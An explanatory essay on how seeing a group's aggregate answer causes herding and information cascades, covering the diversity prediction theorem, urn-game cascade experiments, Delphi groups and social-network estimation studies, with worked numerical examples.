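# Herding in groups whose members can see the group's own answer

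## Why averaging judgments works and what changes when members see the average

A group's combined answer is often better than the individual answers that go into it. In 1907, Francis Galton published evidence that a group's median guess can beat the guesses of experts (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, 2011). This effect is now called the wisdom of crowds. Averages, medians, market prices, popularity counts and majority votes all combine many answers into one, which is called the aggregate.

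The usual explanation of why averaging works assumes that people answer separately. In practice, they can often see the aggregate first. An investor sees the price before trading, a listener sees the download count before picking a song, and a forecaster sees the consensus before publishing a number. People who see the aggregate tend to move towards it, and any such movement is herding, whatever the reason. Some herding is reasonable, because the aggregate contains other people's knowledge and a member who takes it into account will usually be more accurate. But a member improves the group's answer only by adding private information, which is anything the member knows or has observed that the aggregate does not already contain. Members who rely on the aggregate add less of this information. Seeing the aggregate can therefore make each person's answer more accurate while making the group's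 answer less accurate.

### Independence

Averaging works best when members' errors are independent, meaning that, given the true answer, knowing one member's error doesn't help predict another's. Judgments can be similar even when their errors are independent. Two good thermometers on the same wall, for example, show similar readings because both track the temperature. Their errors are not independent if both tend to read high on the same days.

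The Marquis de Condorcet gave the best-known result of this kind in 1785. Suppose a group votes by majority on a question with two possible answers, and each voter independently has the same chance, above one half, of being right. Then the chance that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Estlund, 1994) gives the example of three voters who are each right two times in three. At least two of them are right with probability 20/27, or about 74%. The gain is slower when voters are only slightly better than chance. If each has a 51% chance of being right, a group of 250 is right 62% of the time and a group of 10,000 is right 98% of the time.

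Estlund shows that two voters who defer to the same leader can still be independent. In his example, an opinion leader who does not vote is right 80% of the time. Two voters each agree with the leader 60% of the time and are each right 60% of the time. Estlund sets the probabilities so that both are right in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6), which means that learning one voter is right does not change the odds for the other. In a companion case without the extra deference, the voters are right only 55% of the time, so deference has made them more accurate, and Condorcet's theorem still applies.

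Deference can leave voters independent, but only under narrow conditions. Someone who agrees with a 70%-accurate leader on a random 70% of occasions is right 58% of the time. By Estlund's rule, that voter would have to be right at least 70% of the time for the deference itself to leave independence intact, which requires knowing better than chance when to reject the leader's view. If both voters do better when the leader is right, the leader's successes and failures also tend to make them right or wrong together, and something has to offset that effect exactly. Estlund offers a second table to show that two voters can be independent when the leader is right, when the leader is wrong, and overall, but his figures do not quite show this. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right half the time, yet both are right in 23.75% of those cases instead of the 25% that independence requires. This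 slight tendency to disagree provides the offset, and it would be unwise to count on one in a real group.

### How errors cancel

For numerical answers there is an exact rule. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, credit it to Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in 1994 in work on neural networks. Lorenz and colleagues know it as the diversity prediction theorem:

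squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − diversity

Diversity is the average squared distance between the members' answers and the group's average. Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and they answer 90, 105 and 120. The group's average is 105, so its squared error is 25. The members' own squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, which average 175. Their squared distances from 105 are 225, 0 and 225, so the diversity is 150. Subtracting the diversity from the members' average squared error gives the group's squared error, 175 − 150 = 25.

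*Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) sets out the short proof. Each member's error equals the group's error plus the member's distance from the average. When this sum is squared and averaged over the members, the cross terms vanish because the distances from the average add up to zero. The proof doesn't assume independence, so the rule holds for any group on any question.

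Greater diversity does not by itself make the average more accurate. If the three answers had been 60, 105 and 150, diversity would have been 1,350, nine times as high, but the average would still have been 105 because the members' average squared error would have risen by the same amount, to 1,375. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises arguments that treat diversity as being as valuable as ability, and points out that the two play asymmetric roles in the theorem. If no member makes an error, the average is sure to be right, but disagreement among members does not guarantee an accurate average. The rule is most useful for working out whether the group gains when members change their answers, which happens only if their average squared error falls by more than their diversity does.

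How much independence does a group have left once errors overlap? Suppose n members are each right on average, their errors all have the same variance (the average squared error over many questions), and every pair of errors has the same correlation r. The error variance of the group's average is then that of a single member multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, asked how many independent sources would do equally well. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), give their answer, which is the effective number of judgments:

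n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At r = 0 the formula gives n. At r = 0.2, ten members are worth 3.6 independent ones, a hundred are worth 4.8, and no number is worth more than five, because the formula cannot exceed 1/r. Clemen and Winkler describe such upper bounds as "remarkably low". A new expert who lowers the average correlation can therefore be a better addition than one with a stronger individual record, a point Broomell and Budescu trace to work by Hogarth in 1978.

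### When everyone looks at once

Give every member a signal, meaning the answer that member would give alone. Now let everyone announce a mixture, with weight w on the group's average and weight 1 − w on their own signal. The average depends on the answers and the answers depend on the average, so one has to ask which values of the average are consistent with themselves. Write S for the mean of the signals and M for the mean of the announced answers. Averaging everyone's mixture gives

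M = (1 − w)S + wM

and for any w below 1 the only solution is M = S. The group's answer is what it would have been had nobody looked.

With w = ½, the three people above would announce 97.5, 105 and 112.5. Their average squared error falls from 175 to 62.5 because their diversity falls from 150 to 37.5. The average is still 105, so its squared error stays at 25.

At w = 1, members repeat the average they see, so the equation becomes M = M and any value satisfies it. If the screen shows 140, everyone answers 140, and the average stays at 140 whatever their own signals are. This is the extreme case of the self-reference problem, in which people treat the average as evidence about the world even though it comes only from their own reading of it.

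When w is slightly below 1, the group corrects a wrong starting number, but slowly. Suppose the screen first shows a wrong number and the members revise their answers over several rounds. Each round multiplies the gap between the displayed average and S by w. After ten rounds, about a thousandth of the gap remains at w = 0.5, but 35% remains at w = 0.9.

### When members answer in turn

In most groups, members answer at different times. For example, ten people might answer one after another, each with a signal that has an independent error of variance 1. The first person relies only on their own signal. Each later person gives half the weight to their own signal and half to the average of the earlier answers.

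Half of the second person's answer comes from the first person's signal, so that signal makes up 75% of the average of the first two answers. The third person gives that average half the weight in their own answer, and each later person does the same with the average they see. After ten answers, the first person's signal has about 35% of the weight in the final average, compared with 10% under equal weighting, and the tenth person's has 5%. The final average has an error variance of about 0.175, compared with 0.10 for ten people who had not seen the average, so it is about as accurate as the average of 5.7 independent judgments. But seeing the average reduces the tenth person's own error variance from 1 to about 0.30.

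| Ten people, independent signals | Nobody looks | Half weight on the running average | Ideal reasoners in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal's share of the final average | 10% | 35% | 29% |
| Error variance of the final average | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.171 |
| Effective number of judgments | 10 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Tenth person's own error variance | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Members' average squared error | 1 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
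| Diversity | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

The last two rows connect this to the decomposition. When members put half their weight on the running average, their average squared error falls by 0.58 but their diversity falls by 0.66, so the group's squared error rises by the difference, 0.08.

The average does poorly even when members weigh the earlier answers perfectly, as the right-hand column shows. There, each person sees all the earlier answers in order. The kth person simply gives their own signal a weight of 1/k and the previous answer the remaining weight, because that answer already combines all the earlier signals equally. The tenth answer is then exactly as good as the average of ten people who never saw each other's answers. But the average of the ten answers is hardly better than in the middle column, because the first signal is in all ten answers, the second is in nine, and the last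 is in only one. Someone who understood the procedure would therefore use the final answer instead of the average.

Members who cared only about their own accuracy would not fix the problem in the middle column either. When the tenth person's turn comes, the running average has an error variance of 0.19, so a tenth person who cared only about being accurate should give their own signal a weight of about 16%, well below the half that the example assumes. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) found the same combination of better individual forecasts and a worse consensus on Estimize, a website that collects forecasts of company earnings.

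### How harm enters

Seeing others' answers did no harm when everyone saw them at once with equal weights, but it did when people answered in turn, so the order of answering is the first thing to check in a real group. Van de Rijt and Frey had people state, one after another, which of two answers was correct. Individual votes became more accurate on average, but majorities were more often wrong, according to *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, EUI's summary of the experiments. When they put the same question to 100 people in sequence, later voters eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but on difficult ones the mistaken early majority lasted to the end. The published article, *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision* (2020), contrasts this with groups whose members first vote independently and then revise, where seeing the others'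 votes helps.

Unequal influence can do similar damage even when members don't answer in sequence. If members put different weights on the average, each signal counts in proportion to the weight its owner keeps for it. Suppose nine people give the average a weight of 0.9 and a tenth person ignores it. The tenth person's signal then makes up 53% of the result, and the ten together are worth 3.3 independent judgments. This would be fine if the tenth person knew far more than the rest, but members who ignore the average gain influence regardless of how much they know.

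The form of the answers matters too. Someone who knows the order and the weights can work back from a series of estimates such as 103.7 to the signals behind them, but a yes-or-no choice reveals much less. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) compares people who can see their predecessors' signals with people who can see only their predecessors' actions. Those who see the signals eventually settle on the right choice. When people see only actions, the accuracy of what the crowd knows stops improving at some point, and the crowd often settles on the wrong choice. The cause is an information cascade, in which each person rationally ignores private information and copies earlier choices, so later choices reveal nothing new. The signals in that model are independent given the truth, so the failure isn't caused by overlap in what people originally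 knew.

Members who can see the average may also put less effort into gathering information. In the half-weight example, the tenth person gets an error variance of 0.19 by copying the running average. Getting a signal and weighing it in the best proportion lowers this only to 0.16. If getting the signal takes a day's work, many people will copy instead, and the group never receives the information they would have gathered. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that cascades become more likely when people must pay for their private signals.

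False confidence is a separate harm because it affects how people use the average more than the average itself. An outsider who mistook the ten answers in the half-weight example for independent ones would judge the average's reliability from their spread. That spread implies an error variance of about 0.027, but the real variance is 0.175, so the outsider's margin of error would be about two and a half times too narrow. Members can make the same mistake. Lorenz and colleagues found that people became more confident as their estimates converged, although accuracy had not improved.

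### Herding and shared sources

Agreement among members is weak evidence of herding, because their errors can be correlated even when no member has seen another's answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of secret voting, which stops votes from influencing one another but doesn't remove earlier shared influences, such as a misleading witness or common habits of reasoning. Broomell and Budescu describe thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast the number of pages it would sell in a year, each using the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Part of this correlation is harmless, because all the forecasts followed real changes in sales, and only the correlation of their errors belongs in the effective-number formula. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives a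 clearer example of the problem, finding that nine language models that judged the same items separately were worth about 2.2 independent judges.

Adding members does little to correct errors that come from evidence they all share. In a version of the jury theorem that allows for common evidence, as the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way. If the evidence misleads people one time in ten and otherwise points them to the truth, a jury of a million will still be wrong about one time in ten.

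Herding and shared sources can also both contribute to a group's error. In the experiments of *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), participants whose estimates were too low in the first round, before they had any social information, also tended to estimate too low in later rounds (rank correlation 0.43). A group's average bias in the first round predicted its later error even after adjusting for each participant's own starting bias. Someone who saw only the later rounds might have attributed all of the error to social influence.

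Herding and reliance on a shared source need different remedies. Hiding the aggregate removes herding but doesn't reduce members' reliance on the shared source. New sources of evidence reduce that reliance, but may not help if members still copy the aggregate. Telling the two problems apart requires randomly assigning which members see the aggregate while leaving their other information unchanged.

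## How an information cascade starts in the urn experiment

Economists study cascades with a guessing game. An experimenter rolls a die to choose one of two urns and keeps the choice secret. The red urn contains two red balls and one blue ball, and the blue urn contains two blue balls and one red ball. Players then take turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back, and announcing a guess about which urn it came from. A player earns money only if their own guess is right. Players hear all the earlier guesses but never learn what anyone else drew.

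Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran this game with undergraduates and published the results in 1997. They were testing a theory by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, who had shown in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) that cascades eventually start even among people who reason perfectly and have no wish to conform. Abhijit Banerjee independently reached a similar conclusion, also in 1992.

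### The first four players

Before anyone draws, the odds on the two urns are even. A red ball is twice as likely to come from the red urn as from the blue one. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating odds on new evidence, each red ball a player knows about doubles the odds on the red urn, and each blue ball halves them.

Suppose the first player draws a red ball. The odds on the red urn are now 2 to 1, so the player guesses red, and everyone else can tell from the guess that the ball was red.

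The second player starts from those odds. Another red ball raises them to 4 to 1, and the player guesses red. A blue ball brings them back to even, and in the 1992 model a player who faces even odds tosses a coin.

The third player has heard two red guesses. The first certainly came from a red ball, but the second may have come from a blue ball and a coin toss. If the urn is red, the chance of hearing two red guesses is 2/3 × (2/3 + ½ × 1/3), or 5/9. If the urn is blue, it is 1/3 × (1/3 + ½ × 2/3), or 2/9. The odds on the red urn are therefore 5 to 2. If the third player draws a blue ball, the odds fall to 5 to 4, so red is still more likely. The third player guesses red whatever the ball is, so the others learn nothing about the ball from the guess, and no private information enters the record from then on.

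The fourth player hears three red guesses but knows that the third guess gave no information about the third player's draw. The odds are still 5 to 2, so the fourth player faces the same problem as the third and also guesses red, as does everyone after that.

| Player | Guesses heard | Own ball | Chance that the urn is red | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | none | red | 67% | red |
| Second | red | red | 80% | red |
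| Second | red | blue | 50% | coin toss |
| Third | red, red | red | 83% | red |
| Third | red, red | blue | 56% | red |
| Fourth | red, red, red | blue | 56% | red |
| Third | red, blue | blue | 33% | blue |

In the last row, the second player guesses blue after a red guess, so the others can tell that the second ball was blue. The two balls cancel out as evidence, and the third player is in the same position as the first.

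### How often the line goes wrong

The game therefore proceeds in pairs. Each pair of players starts a correct cascade with probability 5/9, starts a wrong one with probability 2/9, and cancels out with probability 2/9, in which case the next pair starts afresh. A correct cascade is 5/2 times as likely as a wrong one, so in the long run the line ends in a wrong cascade 2 times in 7. Cascades start early, after 2.6 players on average, and the chance that ten players get through without one is about 1 in 1,800.

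A player late in a long line is therefore right about 71% of the time, compared with 67% for someone who guesses alone. A majority vote among 21 people who guess separately would be right about 94% of the time. If players could see the balls that others drew, late players would be almost certain to be right. Hearing only the guesses gives them a seventh of that improvement over guessing alone. More reliable draws help, but Bikhchandani and colleagues show in their 2021 survey of the field that players get less than half of the possible improvement however reliable the draws are.

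### Who pays for the copying

A third player who draws a blue ball after two red guesses can reasonably guess red, because red is right 56% of the time and blue only 44%. But that guess hides the blue ball from later players, who would have liked to know about it. Economists call this an information externality, because each player's choice affects how much others can learn and no player has a reason to take that into account.

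A second player with even odds is just as likely to be right by guessing the colour of their own ball as by tossing a coin. If everyone in that position guessed their own colour, two matching guesses would always come from two matching balls, and a long line would end in the correct cascade 80% of the time instead of 71%.

After a cascade has started, a player who helps others lowers their own chance of being right. Suppose the third player always announced the colour of their own ball after two matching guesses, and everyone knew this. The third player would then be right 67% of the time instead of 71%. The fourth player would be right 76% of the time instead of 71%, gaining exactly as much as the third player lost, and everyone after the fourth would gain at least as much. In a long line, the total gain would far exceed the third player's loss, but the third player would get none of it.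 The group could also avoid the problem by having the first few players guess without hearing one another.

### Why cascades are easy to break

Since a cascade depends on what one or two people drew, very little evidence can end it. Suppose a thousand people have guessed red, and the experimenter then draws a blue ball in front of everyone. The odds on the red urn fall from 5:2 to 5:4. The next player who draws a blue ball will put them at 5:8 and guess blue, so guesses once again depend on what people draw. Even a public clue weaker than a single ball would be enough, as long as it is right more than five times in nine. By contrast, Bikhchandani and colleagues expect conformity that people enforce by punishing dissenters to become harder to break as more people join.

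They also calculated how much occasional public evidence helps. In a line of 1,000 people whose private signals are right three times in four, the chance of ending in the correct cascade is 81% without public evidence, 86% with an average of one public signal in the whole line, and 98% with ten.

Public evidence at the start can make guesses less accurate, though. If the experimenter began with a public clue slightly more reliable than one ball, every player would follow it whatever they drew. The whole line would be right about 67% of the time, compared with 71% without the clue. The same happens if the first player is known to have slightly better information than the others.

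### Finer answers and stronger signals

Cascades form in this game because a guess of red or blue reveals little. Suppose players instead announced how likely they thought the red urn was. After two red draws, a third player would say 67% if they drew a blue ball and 89% if they drew a red one, so everyone could tell which color they had drawn. Later players could then use every earlier draw, and the twenty-first player would be right about 94% of the time.

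Adding a few more options doesn't always prevent a cascade. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues consider players who must answer 0, ½ or 1, and who lose the square of their distance from the truth. If a private signal is right 70% of the time, the first player loses 0.30 on average by following it, but only 0.25 by answering ½. The first player therefore answers ½ whatever the signal is, and so does everyone else. With only 0 and 1 to choose from, the first player would have shown which signal they had. In Banerjee's model, players can choose any number between 0 and 1 and still fall into wrong cascades, because they earn a reward only for choosing exactly the right number. A player who moves slightly away from an earlier player's choice gets no reward if that choice was right, so people either copy exactly or don't copy at all.

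The strength of the private signals matters too. No ball in the urn game can shift the odds by more than a factor of two, so a modest lead in the guesses outweighs any draw. If one player in a hundred could look inside the urn, that player would guess correctly whatever the others had said, and if the guess went against a cascade, everyone afterwards would know why and follow it. In the 1996 working-paper version of their study, Smith and Sørensen proved that, in general, people can settle on the wrong choice for good only if there is a limit to how strong a private signal can be. But they also showed that when the right outcome is inevitable but no single signal settles the question, the average wait until everyone makes the right choice is infinite.

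*Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) and its working paper describe another way for learning to stop. If people have different tastes, an observer may be unable to tell whether a choice reflects someone's tastes or their information. People then keep making different choices forever, many of them guided by private information, but nobody can learn anything more from the record.

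### What players did in the laboratory

In Anderson and Holt's sessions with urns like these, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses made one possible. So most people copied when the theory predicted they would, but a fair number did not.

Alevy, Haigh and List (2006), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment with 55 professionals from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade and 54 students. Groups of five or six played 15 rounds each, and professionals could win $4 a round and students $1. Of the 1,647 guesses, 78% agreed with Bayes' rule. Agreement was lower in the 441 cases where Bayes' rule required players to guess against their own ball, at 61% for students and 49% for professionals.

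By this measure the professionals reasoned worse, yet they didn't earn significantly less. Alevy and colleagues explain this by how reliable the early guesses were. When a third player had heard two matching guesses and drawn the other colour, those guesses would have been right 67% of the time if the first two players never made mistakes and settled ties by following their own ball. Allowing for the mistakes people actually made, the estimate was 59% among students and only 51% among professionals, so a professional in this position lost almost nothing by ignoring the others.

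In other sessions, the experimenters added four red balls to each urn, so that counting guesses could mislead. One urn then contained six red balls and one blue ball, and the other contained five red and two blue. A blue ball was now much stronger evidence than a red one, so someone who knew of two red balls and one blue ball should have bet on the urn with two blue balls. When counting colours gave the wrong answer, 44% of guesses agreed with Bayes' rule, compared with 81% in the other cases. The cascades that the professionals followed were wrong less often (8 times out of 66) than those the students followed (25 out of 99). Unlike the students, the professionals were also more willing to copy players whose earlier guesses had been sound. How far this carries over to trading is uncertain, because the reward for a correct guess was fixed, whereas in a market each purchase can move the price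 and make copying less profitable.

### From urns to ordinary questions

Everyone in an urn game knows how reliable a draw is, but people answering ordinary questions don't know how reliable they or the others are. Seeing earlier answers still made majorities less accurate in the experiments that Frey and van de Rijt reported in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*. Their questions included which of two shapes was larger and when the French Revolution started.

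Eight laboratory sessions each used 25 questions that people tended to get right on their own. The majority was correct on 179 of the 200 questions when people answered separately, and on 160 when they could see the earlier answers. Separate answers produced more correct majorities in seven sessions, and the eighth was a tie.

Individual answers improved in the same experiment. Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, give an example of how individual answers can improve while majority answers get worse. Three groups of three people answer separately, and in each group two people are right. That makes six correct answers out of nine and three correct majorities out of three. Suppose they answer in turn instead. In two of the groups, the third person joins the majority, and all three are right. In the last group, the person who is wrong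 happens to speak first and wins over one of the others. The two groups that gained a correct answer already had correct majorities, so there are now seven correct answers but only two correct majorities.

If a cascade mostly amplifies the first few answers, asking new groups the same question should leave some groups mostly right and others mostly wrong. Yang and Grenier found this pattern when they reanalysed three experiments in which people answered in turn. On questions that people got right about half the time on their own, groups that could see earlier answers tended to split this way, while groups whose members answered separately usually got about half the answers right.

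This unpredictability can help a group when most people's first instinct is wrong. On such questions, 100-person groups reached a correct majority 9% of the time when members answered separately and 30% of the time when they answered in turn. A large group answering separately will almost certainly follow the common mistake, but when people answer in turn, a few correct early answers can lead the others away from it. However, groups of 15 showed no such benefit, and Frey and van de Rijt had few questions of this kind because they designed the experiment to study the easier ones.

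### When people misread the evidence

One objection to the cascade model is that real people don't reason like its players. The urn experiments support this, since many people stuck with their own ball when they should have copied others. In the Chicago experiment, the habit was strongest where counting colours was misleading, and 69% of players there followed their own ball when, by Bayes' rule, they should have gone against it.

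Refusing to join a cascade is a mistake for the individual, but it helps the group by adding a draw to the record that would otherwise be lost. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a slightly overconfident second player will always follow their own signal rather than toss a coin, which benefits everyone from the third player on. In the extreme case, 21 people who all ignored one another would each be right only 67% of the time, but their majority would be right 94% of the time. Careless mistakes, such as a first player drawing red and guessing blue, make the record worse, and they are why the early guesses of the Chicago professionals were so uninformative.

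The economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin studied a more harmful error, in which people treat each earlier answer as if it were based only on the private information of the person who gave it. People who do this count the same evidence many times, because the later answers were already influenced by the earlier ones.

In the urn game with plain guesses, the error of treating every guess as independent evidence doesn't change what anybody guesses, but it makes them too sure. After ten red guesses in a row, a player who understands the game puts the odds on the red urn at 5 to 2, while a player who thinks each guess reflects a separate red ball puts them at 1,024 to 1. If the experimenter then shows everyone a blue ball, the first player will start paying attention to their own draw again, but the second will not. The error therefore takes away the one advantage of a cascade, which is that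 it is easy to break.

The error does even more damage when players announce probabilities, which would otherwise prevent the cascade. Suppose the first five balls are red, red, blue, blue and blue. Players who understand the process would announce a 67%, 80%, 67%, 50% and 33% chance of the red urn. Players who count every announcement as new evidence would announce 67%, 80%, 80%, 94% and 99.6%. By the fifth announcement, they have counted the first ball eight times and the second ball four times. If the first ball is red, no player who makes this error will ever announce a figure below 50%, whatever they draw, and the group almost always ends up nearly certain of the red urn. The group is therefore right only as often as the first ball's color matches the urn, which is 67% of the time. A group that makes this error learns less from announced probabilities than ideal reasoners learn from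 plain guesses.

Guesses alone cannot show how common the error is, because players will copy whether or not they make it. Experimenters have to ask people what they believe, as Kariv (2004) did in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* to separate people who would ignore any signal from people who merely happened to agree with the others. In Frey and van de Rijt's 100-person groups, people in the second half of the line responded more strongly to the share of earlier answers than people in the first half did, even though many of the additional answers were probably copies. This hints at the error but is not conclusive, because a careful reasoner would also give somewhat more weight to a longer record.

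## Estimation groups that are shown their own average

A group can keep its first few answers from carrying too much weight by collecting everyone's answer before anybody sees the average and then letting people revise. The average stays the same if everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards it, but people in real groups move by different fractions. Since 2011 researchers have disagreed about whether showing people the average harms or improves the group's estimate.

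### The Zurich experiment

Lorenz and colleagues recruited 144 students in Zurich and divided them into 12 groups of 12. The students answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how long the border with Italy is and how many murders the authorities registered in 2006. They answered each question in five consecutive rounds. On two questions they received no information between rounds, on two they saw the arithmetic mean of the group's latest answers, and on two they saw every member's answers from all earlier rounds. The experimenters randomly varied which questions had which kind of feedback. An answer within 10% of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss francs, answers within 20% or 40% earned less, and agreeing with the others earned nothing extra.

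Feedback greatly reduced the groups' diversity but did not significantly reduce their error, a combination that Lorenz and colleagues call the social influence effect. Without feedback, neither changed much. In a footnote, they add that group error fell slightly, mainly in groups that saw the average. Later summaries sometimes misreport the change in error. For example, *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer, 2012) states that the groups' error increased, although Schweitzer had worked on the original experiment.

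Lorenz and colleagues also found a "range reduction effect". They counted how many of the 12 answers lay on each side of the truth and took the smaller count as the group's score. The best score is 6, and a score of 0 means that everybody erred in the same direction. Scores were about one point lower with feedback than without, and the drop was larger when people saw only the average. Someone who assumes that the truth lies within the range of such a group's answers is therefore more likely to be wrong.

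The range can miss the truth without the average getting any worse. The three people from the first section answered 90, 105 and 120 when the truth was 100. If each of them gives the average 80% of the weight, their answers become 102, 105 and 108. The truth is now outside the range, but the average is still 105 and nobody is further from the truth than before.

The third effect is the growing confidence described in the first section, which Lorenz and colleagues saw as a trap. Students rated their confidence from 1 to 6 after their first and last answers. Their confidence rose more on questions with feedback than on those without.

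Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that the individual students had become more accurate. Rauhut and his co-authors (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, agreed and pointed out that this follows from the diversity prediction theorem when a group's diversity falls and its error stays the same. But they still saw a danger of "collective tunnel vision", in which a decision maker relies on a range of expert opinions that has become too narrow.

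Some extra confidence was reasonable because students were rating their own answers, which had improved on average. That confidence becomes misleading when someone treats it as a sign that the group's average has improved.

### Which average people see

Guesses about unfamiliar quantities are often lopsided, with many too low and a few far too high. When the students estimated Switzerland's population density, which is 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, their median first answer was 130, but their arithmetic mean was 2,644. Over all six questions, the arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first answer in only 21% of cases.

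Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the answers and converts the result back, so a few huge guesses count for less. For the population question, it was 132. But they showed the students the arithmetic mean, because most people know it from daily life. A few students typed in absurdly large numbers to see how far the displayed mean would jump, and the researchers removed those answers from the analysis.

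Showing a group one kind of average and scoring it by another can make the group seem to improve when its members have only moved toward the number they were shown. Suppose three people answer 10, 100 and 1,000. Their geometric mean is 100 and their arithmetic mean is 370. If everyone moves halfway to 370, their answers become 190, 235 and 685. The arithmetic mean is still 370, but the geometric mean has risen to about 313. Scored by the geometric mean, the group seems to have become much more accurate if the truth is 300, but much less accurate if it is 100.

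The geometric mean of the first answers in Zurich was too low on all six questions, so Lorenz and colleagues suspected that this upward pull explained the small fall in group error. Mavrodiev and colleagues modelled the process and concluded that whether feedback helps depends on where the group starts. They therefore call the question of whether its net effect is good or bad in general "ill-defined".

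Jayles, Sire and Kurvers avoided the mismatch by showing people the geometric mean (*Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, 2021). They asked 216 people, in groups of 12, to estimate 42 quantities, ranging from the marbles in a jar to the stars in the Milky Way. After answering once, each person saw between one and eleven of the other members' answers, either as a list or as a single mean, and then answered again. People who saw a mean also knew how many answers it summarised.

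Individual accuracy improved by similar amounts whether people saw a list of answers or their mean, but people moved further towards a mean than towards a list. They also followed a mean more closely when it summarised more answers, up to about three to five. A group that sees only an average therefore loses more of its members' original answers without gaining much more accuracy. People were also more willing to raise their guesses than to lower them, which helps when most first guesses are too low.

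### The Delphi method

*The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) describes the Zurich result as surprising because older research had found that feedback helps. Much of that research concerned the Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer proposed in 1963. Members first estimate separately. A moderator then shares everyone's estimates and reasons with the group, without names, and the members revise. They repeat this until they agree, or the moderator takes the mean or median of their latest answers.

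Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with senior or forceful members. The written reasons let a member who knows something relevant pass on the fact itself, not just a number that partly depends on it. Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright in which Delphi groups usually did better than both people working separately and ordinary discussion groups. They also cite a 1974 study by Best, in which groups that exchanged reasons as well as statistics were more accurate than those that exchanged only statistics.

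In their own experiment, students at the University of Pennsylvania answered 16 questions twice. Some worked alone throughout. Others spent 90 seconds between the two answers in an online chat with a group of eight to ten, where they could see everyone's first estimates and discuss their reasons. Those who worked alone were no more accurate the second time on any question. Among those who chatted, individual answers improved significantly on 12 of the 16 questions, whether the experimenters paid people for their own accuracy or for the group's. For example, among chatters paid for their own accuracy, the typical error about London's population fell from 4.8 million to 2.2 million.

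These results don't contradict the Zurich experiment, because the comparison was between individuals' answers, which had also improved in Zurich. They also don't show how much of the gain came from the reasons, since everyone who chatted could also see the numbers.

### Equal networks and central figures

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested the group average directly in a larger experiment. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal, the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of people in a photograph who were wearing hats. Everyone answered once alone and then revised their answer twice.

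In some groups of 40, each person saw the average answer of four others, and everyone had the same number of connections. In other groups of 40, one randomly chosen person saw the average answer of the other 39, who saw only that person's answer. Control groups revised their answers without any feedback. There were 13 groups of each of the first two kinds and 8 control groups.

In the equal networks, the error of the group's average fell from 0.70 to 0.62, measured in standard deviations of people's first answers. In the control groups, it hardly changed, from 0.69 to 0.68. Individuals in the equal networks improved more than their groups did. Their average error fell from 0.99 to 0.76, and the spread of answers shrank by 43%.

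Groups with a central person showed no reliable change overall, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when the central person's first answer pulled the group towards the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it pulled the group away. The central person pulled the group towards the truth on 30 of 57 estimates. Choosing a central person with a good record would not have helped much, since accuracy on one kind of question barely predicted accuracy on another (average correlations of 0.04 and 0.03).

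One revision can give a central person great influence. Most people settled somewhere between their own answer and the one they saw, and in the first revision they moved 37% of the way on average. At that rate, the central person's first answer makes up about 38% of the group's average after that revision, compared with 2.5% if all 40 members count equally.

### Why accurate members matter more

The equal networks improved because accurate people tended to revise less. This is partly trivial, since accurate people were often already close to their neighbours' average and had less far to move. But the pattern remained when Becker and colleagues compared people at the same distance from the average they saw, with a correlation of 0.25 between a person's initial error and the size of their revision. The stronger this relationship was in an equal network, the more the group's average improved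 (a correlation of 0.71).

Of the three people who answered 90, 105 and 120, the one at 105 is already at the average, so only the other two move. If the person at 90 moves 20% of the way to the average and the person at 120 moves 60%, their answers become 93 and 111. The group's average falls from 105 to 103, closer to the true value of 100, even though nobody has learned anything from outside the group.

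The table compares this with other arrangements. In the last three rows, everyone moves their answer halfway to what they see. The central person sees the average of the other two, who see only the central person's answer.

| Arrangement | Revised answers | Average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 90, 105, 120 | 105 | 5 |
| All see the average and move halfway | 97.5, 105, 112.5 | 105 | 5 |
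| All see the average; the less accurate of the outer two moves more | 93, 105, 111 | 103 | 3 |
| All see the average; the less accurate of the outer two moves less | 99, 105, 117 | 107 | 7 |
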